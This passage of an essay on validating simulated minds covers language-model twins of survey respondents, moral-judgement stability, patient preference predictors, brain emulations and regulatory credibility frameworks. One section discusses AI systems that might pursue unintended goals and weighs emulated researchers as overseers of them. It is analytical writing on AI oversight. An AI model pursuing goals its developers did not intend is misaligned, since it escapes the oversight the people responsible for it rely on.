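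Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions in the twins' answers as a group, such as too little variety and exaggerated links between opinions. Compared with demographics alone, the richer data removed about half of the typical distortion, and fine-tuning removed about 69%. The exception was excessive rationality in the games, which neither method reduced. The fine-tuned model, Qwen3.5-27B, had learned from other participants' answers to the same survey questions, an advantage that few real uses would offer.

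Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. They state that the study's design, data collection and initial analyses predate the company.

Twins can also work when they are built from data collected for other purposes. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. They tested three models, Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, on 183 held-out questions. Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, and Qwen 3 had the highest correlation across people, 0.59. In one version of the Qwen 3 twins, accuracy rose from about 65% with no personal information to 76% with all the personal information. This gain was several times larger than the one Peng and colleagues found.

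The difference may be partly due to what the researchers asked. Many of the German questions concern facts about a person's job, housing, income or migration, which are easier to work out from other facts. Only about seven of the 183 concern attitudes, values or personality. The held-out questions were also a random selection from the same survey, so the twins often had closely related answers to work from. Park and colleagues' survey-based twins had a similar advantage, but the team's interviews also improved predictions, and those followed a script that other researchers had written for a different project. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, which is closer to using a woman's emails to predict her view of a feeding tube.

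Newer models might also explain part of the gap, but the evidence is mixed. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on their own studies, and neither did better than GPT-4.1, whose correlation reached 0.232 with its randomness turned off. Wang and colleagues compared older and newer models on what Democrats and Republicans think of each other, where knowing a person's party should help the prediction. The average correlation across people rose from 0.190 with GPT-4.1-mini to 0.222 with GPT-5.4, but fell slightly from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8. All the newer models matched the human averages better. In Zhang and Ma's tests, DeepSeek V4-Flash was no more accurate about individuals than the two older DeepSeek models, though it reproduced 11 of 16 experimental effects, compared with their seven.

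Nobody has yet published a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on Peng and colleagues' studies. Other researchers could run one because the data are public. It would help show how much of Park and colleagues' better result comes from the model and how much from the questions.

### When averages are enough

Many uses don't require a twin to match its original. A company that wants to know which of two slogans more people will prefer needs only the totals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and needs no interviews. On opinion surveys, about 6% of its simulated answers would have to change for the totals to match the real ones, similar to the share for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. The system correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics.

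Averages need checking too. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer typically differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. They calculate that this is about the error expected from surveying only ten people. Surveying more people would reduce the error, but adding more twins wouldn't help much because they share biases.

Park and colleagues' twins were good at predicting which of five psychology experiments would have larger effects, with a correlation of 0.92, but they typically exaggerated the effects by a factor of 4.9. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a researcher who used the twins to plan a study could recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed.

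For a decision about one patient, her twin is useful only if it predicts how she differs from other women her age, because her doctors could get good averages from a survey.

### What carries over to brain emulations

The baselines carry over most directly to emulations. Testers should measure the person's self-agreement and also compare her emulation's score with the score that someone else's emulation gets on the same questions. If a neighbour's emulation predicts her answers equally well, the score reflects what the two of them have in common. Testers should also check people with unusual views separately, since GPT-4's errors on openness were largest for the least open users.

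Testers would need emulations of many people to do all this. With only one original, they couldn't measure whether people who give higher answers have emulations that also give higher answers. Language-model copies are cheap enough to make by the thousand, but the first emulations of people probably won't be.

The twins' particular errors may not carry over to brain emulations. A language model can give the correct number of African countries even if the person couldn't, because it has learned from other people's writing. An accurate emulation would have only the brain's knowledge. Its errors would be more likely to come from a missing chemical signal or a badly estimated synapse, and could make it erratic rather than too sensible. But if engineers fill gaps in a scan with typical values from other brains, the emulation may well drift towards the average person, as twins do.

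Neither a twin's success nor its failure is evidence about whether a model built from a brain scan would work, because a twin copies a person's answers without copying the mechanism that produced them. A twin that predicts survey answers well shows that the person's other answers contain useful information.

Researchers also can't silence a neuron in a twin and compare the effect with the same change in the person. The closest equivalent is to remove the person's record, or replace it with someone else's, and see whether the twin's answers get worse. The fly researchers did something similar when they shuffled the wiring of their models. With an emulation, testers could replace the person's connectome with someone else's to check that the person's own wiring matters, then disturb individual circuits to see whether the effects match those in the person.

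## Evidence about values and judgements

The comparisons so far use the person's own answers as the standard. That standard is somewhat unstable for moral questions, because people often answer the same question differently a week later.

### How stable moral judgements are

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could save five lives by sacrificing one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it. About a week later they rated the same actions again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories seem less familiar. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The rate of these reversals ranged from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas.

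The researchers saw little sign that people had changed their minds because they had found better reasons, which would have been no fault. A reasoned change should last, but people who had already changed a rating were more likely to change it again when asked a third time. About 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Some of the instability may come from the method, since people may take less care over an imaginary dilemma in an online survey than over a real decision. But it isn't limited to dilemmas, since *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that people's agreement with general moral statements was about equally unstable.

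Choices about scarce kidneys are closer to the decisions that doctors face. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in the years of life they stood to gain, how long they had waited, how many elderly relatives depended on them, how much they could work afterwards and how overweight they were. In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered 60 such questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order.

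Participants stuck to their usual choice about 99% of the time on three pairs that nearly everyone judged the same way, and 86–88% of the time on three that divided people. Only five of the 52 made the same choice every time on all six pairs. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, because participants took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They were least consistent when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

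A copy may have one correct answer to give in an easy case, but a probability is the better target in a close call. The odds would also be more useful to a doctor than a yes or no. If the stroke patient would refuse the feeding tube nine times in ten, her doctors have a much stronger reason to withhold it than if she would refuse six times in ten.

Because people's answers change from day to day, it is also harder to tell one person from another. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each participant's answers from each session, then compared the models' choices across all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person from different days agreed on about 80% of pairs. Models of different people agreed on about 73%, but these used all of each person's sessions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. To estimate how much of the disagreement came from fitting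 models to so few answers, the researchers invented people who always followed one fixed rule. Models of such a person from different days agreed on about 89% of pairs, so the gap between 80% and 89% probably reflects real changes in how people chose.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 404 people, who changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers then trained models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable, and it tended to rise with time since training.

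Deciding which changes a copy should follow is harder. Many participants relied on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. Their earlier answers deserve more weight if they were getting tired, but their later answers do if they were working out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't distinguish these explanations from a record of choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons. Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on all three studies, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, though these results don't suggest that its work will be easy.

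### Substituted judgement in medicine

When a patient can't decide, doctors in many countries already ask a relative or another surrogate to choose as the patient would have chosen. This standard is called *substituted judgement*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates it into the factual question of what the patient would decide in her present circumstances if she could, and the moral claim that the right thing to do is whatever she would have decided.

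Surrogates often wrongly predict what a patient would choose. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary illnesses and surrogates independently predicted their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the review covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and that over 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive. The 68% figure measures agreement only with what patients said while they could still speak.

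Accuracy also varies widely. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median of 71% in studies that asked about dementia and similar conditions, with results ranging from 33% to 100%. Some errors may occur because people assume others think as they do. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants expected their partners to choose much as they would. Discussing these decisions beforehand may not help much. *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which earlier conversations didn't make surrogates significantly more accurate, though a 1994 study in the dementia review did find an improvement.

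A machine wouldn't have to be very accurate to match these results. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a *patient preference predictor* that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, attitudes and treatment wishes, and a statistical model would estimate what someone like the patient would most likely want. Critics objected that such a model doesn't respect the patient's autonomy, because it relies on facts about other people rather than her own reasons. To meet this objection, Earp and colleagues designed their personalised predictor, the one at the stroke patient's bedside, to learn from her own words.

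*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presented the first machine-learning version of the idea. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information that medical records are likely to contain, and a third used more detail about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best model's accuracy was 70.6%.

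That is only slightly better than the surrogates in the 2006 review, and it may be little better than giving everyone the most common answer. In a similar comparison, *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that giving everyone the average answer scored higher than the Twin-2K-500 twins did. The Swiss models also learned from survey answers, so their success doesn't show that a language model can learn a patient's wishes from her emails.

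Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a model trained on a patient's personal records can't help even in principle. If the records contain evidence of what she wanted, her family and doctors can read it themselves, with more context than a model's answer preserves. If they don't, the model will at best fall back on what people in general want and make it sound like her own view.

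The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. Relevant clues may be scattered through twenty years of emails that nobody has time to read, and a model might combine hundreds of clues that are each too weak to settle anything alone. Researchers could measure how much this helps by giving some people the emails and others the model's prediction, then comparing how accurately the two groups predict what the writer says she wants. If the people who read the emails did just as well, Marchegiani would be right that the model is unnecessary, at least for patients whose families have time to read the emails.

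A patient may also want something different after she falls ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life preferences were stable but about 30% changed theirs unpredictably. If all of those patients had changed their minds about the treatment in question, a patient's own earlier statement would predict her later wish only about 70% of the time, no better than a typical surrogate. Such changes are as much a problem for relatives and written instructions as for software.

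Apart from accuracy, another possible reason to involve a family is that some patients may care more about having people they love make the decision than about getting exactly the treatment they would have picked. But *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that relatives find it stressful to feel solely responsible for a guess on which a life may depend. A prediction could relieve some of that stress without taking the decision away from them. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest using predictions to help decide what is in the patient's best interests. The patient's likely wishes would then be one consideration among several, so a mistaken prediction might do less harm.

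### What people say, choose and do

Almost all of this evidence consists of answers about imaginary cases. Testers could also look at what a person says she values, or what she does when the outcome is real. The stroke patient might have said she valued independence above everything and told a researcher she would refuse a feeding tube, yet agreed to every treatment her doctors offered.

People's answers can be inconsistent even when nothing is at stake. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions how important each feature of the kidney patients was to them, and found discrepancies between their answers and the importance that models inferred from their choices. In *Moral preference reversals*, six studies with 719 people, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that participants could reverse their view of which of two actions was more moral when asked in a different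 but equivalent way. Real stakes add a further difficulty. Park and colleagues' twins predicted survey answers much better than they predicted choices in games for real money.

Language models can judge people much as humans do but make different choices based on those judgements. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models stories about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has damaged their own health, for example by drinking heavily. The models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 out of 5 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. But when asked who should get the kidney, most people chose the other patient, while the models usually chose a lottery. Letting the models reason at length raised most of their responsibility scores but, if anything, made them favour a lottery more.

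Those models answered as generic study participants, not as copies of particular people, but a twin might default to the same preference for a lottery when its person's record doesn't cover the question. If it did, a tester who asked only about responsibility would find that the twin and the person agreed, and a hospital that then let the twin allocate kidneys would get decisions the person would reject.

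A test should therefore ask for the kind of output people will rely on. If a copy will choose treatments, testers should score its treatment choices, comparing them with the person's real past choices wherever those exist. For the stroke patient, these might include an operation she refused or a legal document in which she turned down certain treatments, provided the copy was never given this information. Where there are no real choices to use, testers have to use imaginary cases. Her stated values are weaker evidence of what she would choose, but they can help explain a mismatch between her choices and the copy's.

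A person's real choices aren't always the right standard for judging a simulated copy of them. Suppose a woman smoked all her life and always said she wished she could stop. A copy that reaches for a cigarette predicts her behaviour correctly, but one that asks for help quitting may represent her values better. Testers need to decide before they see the results whether the copy should match her behaviour or her values. Otherwise they can excuse a failure on one standard by saying the copy met the other.

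### Questions the original never faced

People may want to consult a copy about something its original never considered. The stroke patient's doctors might offer a treatment invented after her stroke, and an emulation might run long enough to face technologies nobody has imagined. Testers would have no recorded answer to compare with the copy's, so they need another way to determine what a faithful answer would be.

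One option is to require the copy to give the answer she would have given straight away. Testers can check this by asking her about a subject that is new to her while she is well, and comparing the copy's answers with hers. The test is quick, but a first answer to an unfamiliar question may be little more than a guess. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews about kidney patients in which two participants, as soon as they had to give reasons, changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should count. A copy that reproduced their first answers would have preserved views they gave up within minutes.

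Testers could instead ask for the answer she would reach after deliberation. They would give her the facts, the best arguments on each side and perhaps a week to think, then give the copy the same material and compare the final answers. This fits substituted judgement better, because a patient who could decide for herself would normally talk to her doctors first. It also resembles the philosophical method of *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person revises her judgements about particular cases and her general principles until they fit together. Testers should ask her again later to see whether deliberation has settled her view. Some people may still waver, and others may reach different conclusions depending on which argument they hear first.

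The most demanding standard is that the copy should change its mind when the person would. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which people sometimes gave up a moral belief after hearing a compelling counter-argument, or after realising that it conflicted with a principle they held. Testers can therefore use an argument as a perturbation test, presenting it to both the person and the copy to see whether both change their minds.

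Suppose she and three copies begin with identical answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. Each then hears one counter-argument per question, and she changes 20 answers.

| Copy | Answers it changes | Changes it shares with her | Final answers that match hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its mind | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Changes as often as she does, but on unrelated questions | 20 | 4 | 68 |
| Changes mostly where she does | 20 | 15 | 90 |

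The first copy, which ignores every argument, matches more of her final answers than the second, which changes its mind as often as she does. Neither has captured how she responds to reasons. We can see this by counting the changes of mind each copy shares with her. The second copy shares four, as many as chance alone would produce, while the third shares 15, far more than chance would produce.

Testers would also need to repeat some questions without any argument, because people reverse some of their answers anyway. If she would have changed 14 of the 20 without hearing an argument, the arguments explain few of her changes. Bad arguments are useful too, because a copy that is persuaded by all of them isn't following her reasons. She can hear an argument for the first time only once, whereas testers can reset the copy and try again. They would have one response from her to compare with many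 from the copy, so they would need to pool the results over many questions.

For a decision that the original person would have made on the spot, it is enough to compare her first answers with the emulation's. For most medical choices, the comparison should use answers given after deliberation. If people want to consult an emulation long after the original has died, they are relying on how it will respond to facts and arguments that she never heard, so tests of how it changes its mind are the most relevant. But those tests could last only months or perhaps a few years, so they would be weak evidence about an emulation that goes on reflecting for a century.

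### Why a faithful copy may not be trustworthy

A copy could pass all these tests and still give bad advice, because it would inherit its original's faults. If the stroke patient feared feeding tubes because of a false rumour, a faithful copy would refuse one for the same bad reason. Many people would accept that, since patients have a right to make their own mistakes. But that right doesn't extend to a copied judge who sentences other people. If the original judge was harsher on defendants from one part of town, the copy would be too, and a high fidelity score would only confirm that they shared the bias. For decisions that affect others, testers also have to measure honesty, competence and fairness directly.

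Even excellent behavior is evidence of a person's character only in the conditions where people have observed it. An emulation might run much faster than a brain. It wouldn't notice the difference in a virtual world running at the same speed, but at 1,000 times normal speed, a one-minute wait for a reply from someone outside would feel like nearly 17 hours. A patient person might become lonely or stop consulting anyone.

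A thousand copies of one adviser would share her blind spots, and they might also face temptations that she never did, such as the chance to outvote everyone else.

Self-modification could change an emulation so gradually that testers would see no cause for concern at any single step. Suppose they approve any upgrade that leaves 99% of its judgements unchanged. If each upgrade alters a random 1%, 100 upgrades will leave only about 37% of the original judgements untouched (0.99¹⁰⁰). Testers should therefore compare every new version's answers with the original's own answers, as well as with those of the previous version.

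Losing a body may also change what an emulated person wants. Hunger, pain, tiredness and hormones influence people's desires, and an emulation might lack them or have crude substitutes. Linssen and Koene also warn that companies might sell cheaper emulations with less biological detail, and that these could suffer from mental disorders that don't occur in nature. They imagine a computer virus that tortures an emulation until someone pays a ransom. An attacker with that much control could presumably also force an honest emulation to lie.

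Testers can't observe how the original person would behave at 1,000 times normal speed or without a body. They could begin with an emulation that matches her under ordinary conditions, copy it, and change one condition at a time for the copy. Differences between the two would show how each change affects the emulation. They wouldn't show whether the original would have changed the same way, but someone deciding whether to trust the emulation mainly needs to know whether its judgement gets worse.

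### Emulations as trusted thinkers about AI

Some supporters of brain emulation hope it will make advanced AI safer to develop. They worry that AI systems could become more capable than people while pursuing goals that nobody intended. An emulation of a careful, honest researcher would begin with that researcher's values, whereas engineers have to train values into an AI system and may fail. Many copies could then check the work of AI systems faster than living people can. A more ambitious plan is to enhance such an emulation step by step until it is superhuman, and a more modest one is to study it as a working example of human values.

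Timing is the most obvious problem. Nobody has emulated a mouse's brain yet, and AI is advancing much faster than brain emulation. Emulations would probably arrive too late to oversee the AI systems that worry supporters of emulation, unless governments successfully paused AI development for many years. AI could speed up the neuroscience, but then people would be relying on untrusted AI systems to build the minds meant to check them.

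The first emulations would probably also be expensive and slow. A computer would have to simulate some 86 billion neurons, many of which are irrelevant to checking AI systems. For the same money, a laboratory could probably hire many living researchers or run many more AI systems.

The argument also depends on a level of fidelity that would be very hard to demonstrate. Alcohol can impair a person's judgement without altering the brain's wiring, so an emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might behave like someone permanently drunk. A small error in how its synapses change might not show for weeks and then slowly alter its personality. If engineers used machine learning to fill the gaps in a brain scan, they would be adding parts that didn't come from the person, which would weaken the claim that the emulation has human values from the start. Even a perfect copy would have more power than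 the original person ever had, and would face stranger conditions.

Research on emulation could increase the danger. Long before anyone can copy a whole person, neuroscientists may discover how parts of the brain learn and plan. AI companies could use those discoveries to build more capable systems without making them safer.

Emulations could still be useful if AI development stops for long enough to build and test them. The case for them would be strongest for work that needs human judgement at more than human speed. For most other work, living people can already check what AI systems do, which doesn't require proof that an emulation is faithful.

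## How the evidence combines into a decision to rely on a simulated mind

A hospital that wanted to consult an emulation might have tests of its neurons, recordings, behavioural scores and answers to moral questions, none of them conclusive. Someone would have to decide whether this evidence was enough. Medical device regulators already make similar decisions about simulated implants and organs, and they start from the harm a wrong answer could do.

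### Matching the evidence to the risk

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for computer models of medical devices. Engineers already knew how to test such models, so ASME focused on how much testing a model needs for a given use. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is based on the standard.

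A manufacturer begins with the *question of interest*, the decision that the model will help to make. When the FDA presented the guidance in January 2024, it used a metal implant as its example. A suitable question is whether the implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads it is likely to meet, because "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The question also has to concern the real world rather than the model, so the stroke patient's doctors should ask whether she would refuse a feeding tube in her present condition, not whether the model is a good copy of her.

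The manufacturer then states the *context of use*, which covers what the model represents, which of its outputs people will use and what other evidence they will consult. For the stroke patient, the manufacturer might state that her doctors will consider the model's prediction alongside her children's views.

These two statements determine the *model risk*, the possibility that relying on the model will lead to a wrong decision that harms someone. As in NASA's scoring, this risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The patient's model would have little influence if her doctors treated it as one opinion among several, and a lot if they relied on it alone. The consequences of a wrong decision are severe either way, because she could die against her wishes or live for years with a treatment she would have refused.

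The higher the risk, the more rigorous the tests should be. For each aspect of testing, the manufacturer writes a scale and chooses a level on it. The scale for physical samples, for instance, might run from one sample to several to a statistically meaningful number. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer explain before the tests why the planned evidence would be enough, and ask the agency to comment on the plan. After the tests, the manufacturer has to make the case again with the actual results, and may argue that the model is good enough even if it missed some of its goals. The FDA sets no passing score, and its staff acknowledge that these justifications are sometimes subjective.

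The guidance lists eight kinds of evidence without ranking them. One is population-based validation, in which the manufacturer compares a group of simulated patients with data on a real population but doesn't check any simulated patient individually. Language-model twins that reproduce a survey's totals have passed this kind of test, but the stroke patient's doctors can't use such a result to judge whether a simulation of their patient is faithful.

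Someone at the presentation asked whether a manufacturer could win approval for a device in the highest risk class with simulations alone. An FDA reviewer said this was possible in theory but would be quite challenging in practice, because the model's influence would be at its maximum.

The guidance covers models based on physical or biological principles and excludes pure machine learning, so it would not cover a language-model twin. NASA's 2026 advice on AI models fits such a twin better. An emulation might combine equations for neurons with values estimated by machine learning. FDA staff suggest assessing the two components of such hybrids separately as far as possible.

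### A mechanical heart valve

*Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves* applies these steps to an artificial valve with two hinged leaflets, which controls the flow of blood out of the heart. One question is whether the valve has an acceptable effective orifice area, a measure of how wide an opening it gives the blood. Engineers normally find out by pumping fluid through a real valve in pulses. A simulation could replace that experiment completely, and its influence would then be high.

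Engineers can also use simulation to study whether the valve will damage blood cells or cause clots. For those questions they would combine the simulation with experiments, so it would have less influence on the decision. They have to justify the two uses separately, even though both concern the same valve.

How accurate a simulation has to be depends partly on how close its prediction is to the level that would change the decision. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* makes this point about blood flowing through a channel that narrows and widens. Engineers use the simulation's prediction of shear stress to judge whether red blood cells will stay intact. If damage began at 600 units, an error of 50 wouldn't matter when the prediction was 100, but it could make a dangerous device look safe when the prediction was 580. Likewise, an error of 10 percentage points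 wouldn't matter if the stroke patient's model gave a 95% chance that she would refuse the feeding tube, but it could reverse the conclusion if the model gave 55%.

The FDA still listed its 2023 guidance as final in April 2026. Researchers have also extended the approach to models of individual patients. *Credibility Assessment of the Patient-Specific Modeling of the Aneurysmal Ascending Thoracic Aorta* (2025) concerns people with a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. It explains that regulators class digital twins that help doctors treat a particular patient as medical-device software, so developers must have the twins' predictive accuracy certified.

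### Why approval has to expire

A person changes much more than a heart valve does after testing. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) concludes that developers must keep validating a digital twin for as long as people use it. Its definition of a digital twin is narrower than the one given earlier, because it requires the twin to receive new data from its original and inform decisions that may in turn change the original. By that definition, the stroke patient's model stopped being a digital twin when her stroke cut off new evidence of her views.

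The National Academies list several changes that can make old test results unreliable. The person being simulated may change. For example, a woman may see independence differently after she is widowed. Her data may change because she switches from long emails to short voice messages. A company may replace the language model that her digital twin runs on. Or a hospital that tested the twin only on questions about appointments may start asking it about surgery.

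Software changes are the easiest to deal with. *Validation Hierarchy and Building a Credibility Case Using Validation Suites* criticises engineers who assume that tests from three versions ago are probably still good. A hospital could automatically rerun questions the woman has already answered, provided nobody uses her answers to train the new version. If she has changed, the stored answers are out of date and the hospital needs new ones.

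If she follows the twin's recommendations, her choices will match its predictions more often, even if it has learned nothing about her. Testers should therefore use questions she hasn't consulted it about.

Continual validation is still mostly an aim. The National Academies call for research into how to do it. They also report hearing the view, at several meetings, that publicity about digital twins exceeds the evidence of their success.

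### How much a passed test should count

The FDA leaves it to manufacturers to argue that their evidence as a whole is sufficient. Parker (2020) observes in *Model Evaluation* that modellers often leave this argument implicit. She describes a Dutch study whose team declared a water-management model adequate after answering yes to a series of questions about it, without explaining why those answers were enough. Probability theory offers one way to make the reasoning explicit.

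Imagine that a copy is either faithful enough for its intended use or a mere imitator. A pass changes the odds that it is faithful as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a faithful copy passes ÷ chance that an imitator passes)

The table compares two tests, starting from odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance that the copy is faithful.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a faithful copy passes | 95% | 95% |
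| Chance that an imitator passes | 90% | 10% |
| Effect of a pass on the odds | × 1.06 | × 9.5 |
| Chance that the copy is faithful after a pass | 21% | 70% |
| Effect of a failure on the odds | × 0.5 | × 0.06 |
| Chance that the copy is faithful after a failure | 11% | 1.4% |

A faithful copy is equally likely to pass either test, so the hard test carries more weight only because an imitator is less likely to pass it. About 42 independent passes on the easy test would equal one pass on the hard one. The video of the walking fly was weak evidence because an imitator could easily produce the same behavior. By contrast, if a faithful copy would share an unusual weakness with the original 95% of the time and an imitator 5% of the time, finding that weakness in a simulation multiplies the odds that it is faithful by 19.

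Testers can estimate the imitator's chance of passing from baselines like those used for language-model twins, such as a model that knows only the woman's age and background, or a copy of her sister. The safest assumption is that an imitator would do as well as the best of these. The faithful copy's chance is harder to estimate because no copy is known to be faithful, but testers can use the woman's own performance when retested as a substitute. They must also judge how likely the copy was to be faithful before the test. Someone who started at 1% would raise that to only about 9% after the copy passed the hard test.

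Two passes on hard tests would multiply the odds by 9.5 × 9.5, or about 90, if the results were independent. But perhaps both tests cover subjects in the woman's emails, and the imitator has learned from those emails. If it passes one test, it might have an 80% chance of passing the other. The second pass then multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, and the two passes together multiply them by about 11. From the same starting point, the chance that the copy is faithful rises to 74%, compared with 96% if the results were independent.

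Different pieces of evidence about an emulation could share a cause. One mistake in the wiring diagram might affect both the emulation's brain activity and its behaviour. Two laboratories might use the same software to fill gaps in the scan, or the people who designed the tests might share a false belief with the people who built the emulation. A memory that nobody wrote down, a response to a disturbance and an answer to an unfamiliar moral question are less likely to have a common explanation, though they could still depend on the same scan.

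Results for separate components can't simply be multiplied together. Parker points out that an error in one part of a model may not count against the model if another part reliably compensates for it, so testers sometimes need to know how the parts work together before they can interpret a result.

The stakes determine how high the odds need to be. Let p be the chance that the copy is faithful enough, B the benefit of relying on it if it is, and C the harm of relying on it if it isn't. Relying on it is worthwhile on average when

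p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p/(1 − p) > C/B

If the possible harm is as large as the benefit, the odds that the simulation is faithful need only be better than even, and one pass on the hard test raises them from 1:4 to about 2.4:1. If the harm is ten times the benefit, two independent passes are enough. If it is 1,000 times the benefit, the hospital needs four. Independent evidence is hard to obtain when everything comes from one person and one copying process, so it may be impossible to collect enough when the stakes are highest.

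### The objection that validation is impossible

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. By "verify" they mean prove true. This is possible only in a closed system, where nothing outside the description can affect the result. They imagine someone who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but she goes out because her mother has died. Her statement wasn't false, but it was incomplete because it didn't allow for such an event. A model of a person has the same weakness, because the person's choice may depend on something nobody thought to include.

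A correct prediction doesn't prove a model true either. Finding the writer at home doesn't show that it is raining, because she may have stayed in for another reason. Different models can produce the same result, or two errors in one model can cancel out, as the lobster circuits and the two-neuron example showed. Modellers often tune a model to half their data, compare it with the other half, and tune it again if it doesn't fit. Oreskes and colleagues consider that comparison just another part of calibration.

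A good record does not guarantee that a model will work in future. In a review of five studies that checked a model's predictions against later events, none of the models had predicted those events accurately. The modellers had usually misunderstood the system or failed to foresee a change in it.

Oreskes and colleagues accept that tests can support a model, and that more numerous and varied successes make it more probable that the ideas behind it are sound. This is compatible with the odds calculation, in which even a long series of passes never brings the probability to 100%. They object partly to the word "validated", because it implies a simple yes or no when most models fit some data well and other data badly.

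Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, argues that validation is meant to show only that a model meets stated criteria for its intended use, not that the model is true. If the context changes, the modellers must validate it again. They can widen its permitted use one case at a time, which Rykiel calls *qualification*. If the model fails in a new setting, it remains approved for the old one.

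Parker develops the reply by arguing that modellers should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Trying to confirm the model as a whole makes little sense, because modellers simplify deliberately and so usually know from the start that it is false in some respects. She distinguishes a model that succeeds on one occasion from one that is reliable across a type of use, defined by who uses it, how and in what circumstances. The stroke patient's doctors need a reliable model, because they could never find out whether a single prediction had succeeded.

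This reply answers the claim that validation is impossible, but someone still has to choose the criteria. Oreskes and colleagues had already pointed out, in discussing nuclear waste, that a model may be adequate for showing that a site complies with the regulations, but the regulations themselves may be inadequate. They also defend testing models outside their intended use, which a group of nuclear-waste modellers had called a waste of resources. Success on varied problems supports the ideas behind a model, and failure can reveal its limits. A twin that predicts a woman's medical choices but not how she treats her friends might be relying on a shortcut that will eventually fail in medicine too.

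It may also be unclear who is responsible for choosing the criteria. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) argues from a case in microbiome research that judging data by their fitness for a purpose can work badly when different people generate and use them. Simulated minds could raise a similar problem, because the company that builds an emulation can't foresee every use and the hospital that uses it may not know what the company simplified.

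### Whether general judgement is a purpose

People who hope to consult an emulation on whatever comes up want its general judgement. That purpose is too broad for Rykiel's and Parker's reply to work, and "Does she have good judgement?" is too vague for the same reason as "Is the device safe?" One of Parker's examples is a model that predicts whether the sea will rise above a set level at particular places on the coast within 48 hours. Forecasters can define success for that model and check its predictions against a sample of storms. But nobody can draw a representative sample of all the questions an adviser might face, and people disagree about what a good answer to many of them would be.

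We rely on the general judgement of other people, however, and nobody validates a human judge for every kind of case. We have confidence in human judgement because we have long experience of human beings, whose brains work in broadly the same way, and we allow appeals to limit the damage a bad judge can do. We could extend some of that confidence to an emulation if it worked by the same mechanisms as a human brain, but only as far as the evidence about its mechanisms supported it. Tests of its parts and its responses to disturbances would therefore be more valuable for general use than for a narrow use, where enough behavioural tests might be sufficient. We couldn't extend the same confidence to a language-model twin, because it works differently.

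Rykiel's qualification is more practical because testers can approve an emulation for one narrow purpose and extend the approval as it passes tests for others. Parker also suggests looking for an easier purpose when the evidence can't support a hard one. For example, climate scientists may be able to show that a model identifies possible outcomes even if they can't show that it predicts the actual one. Similarly, an emulation might be good enough to raise points that other people have missed long before it is good enough to make decisions.

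### One adviser at three levels of stakes

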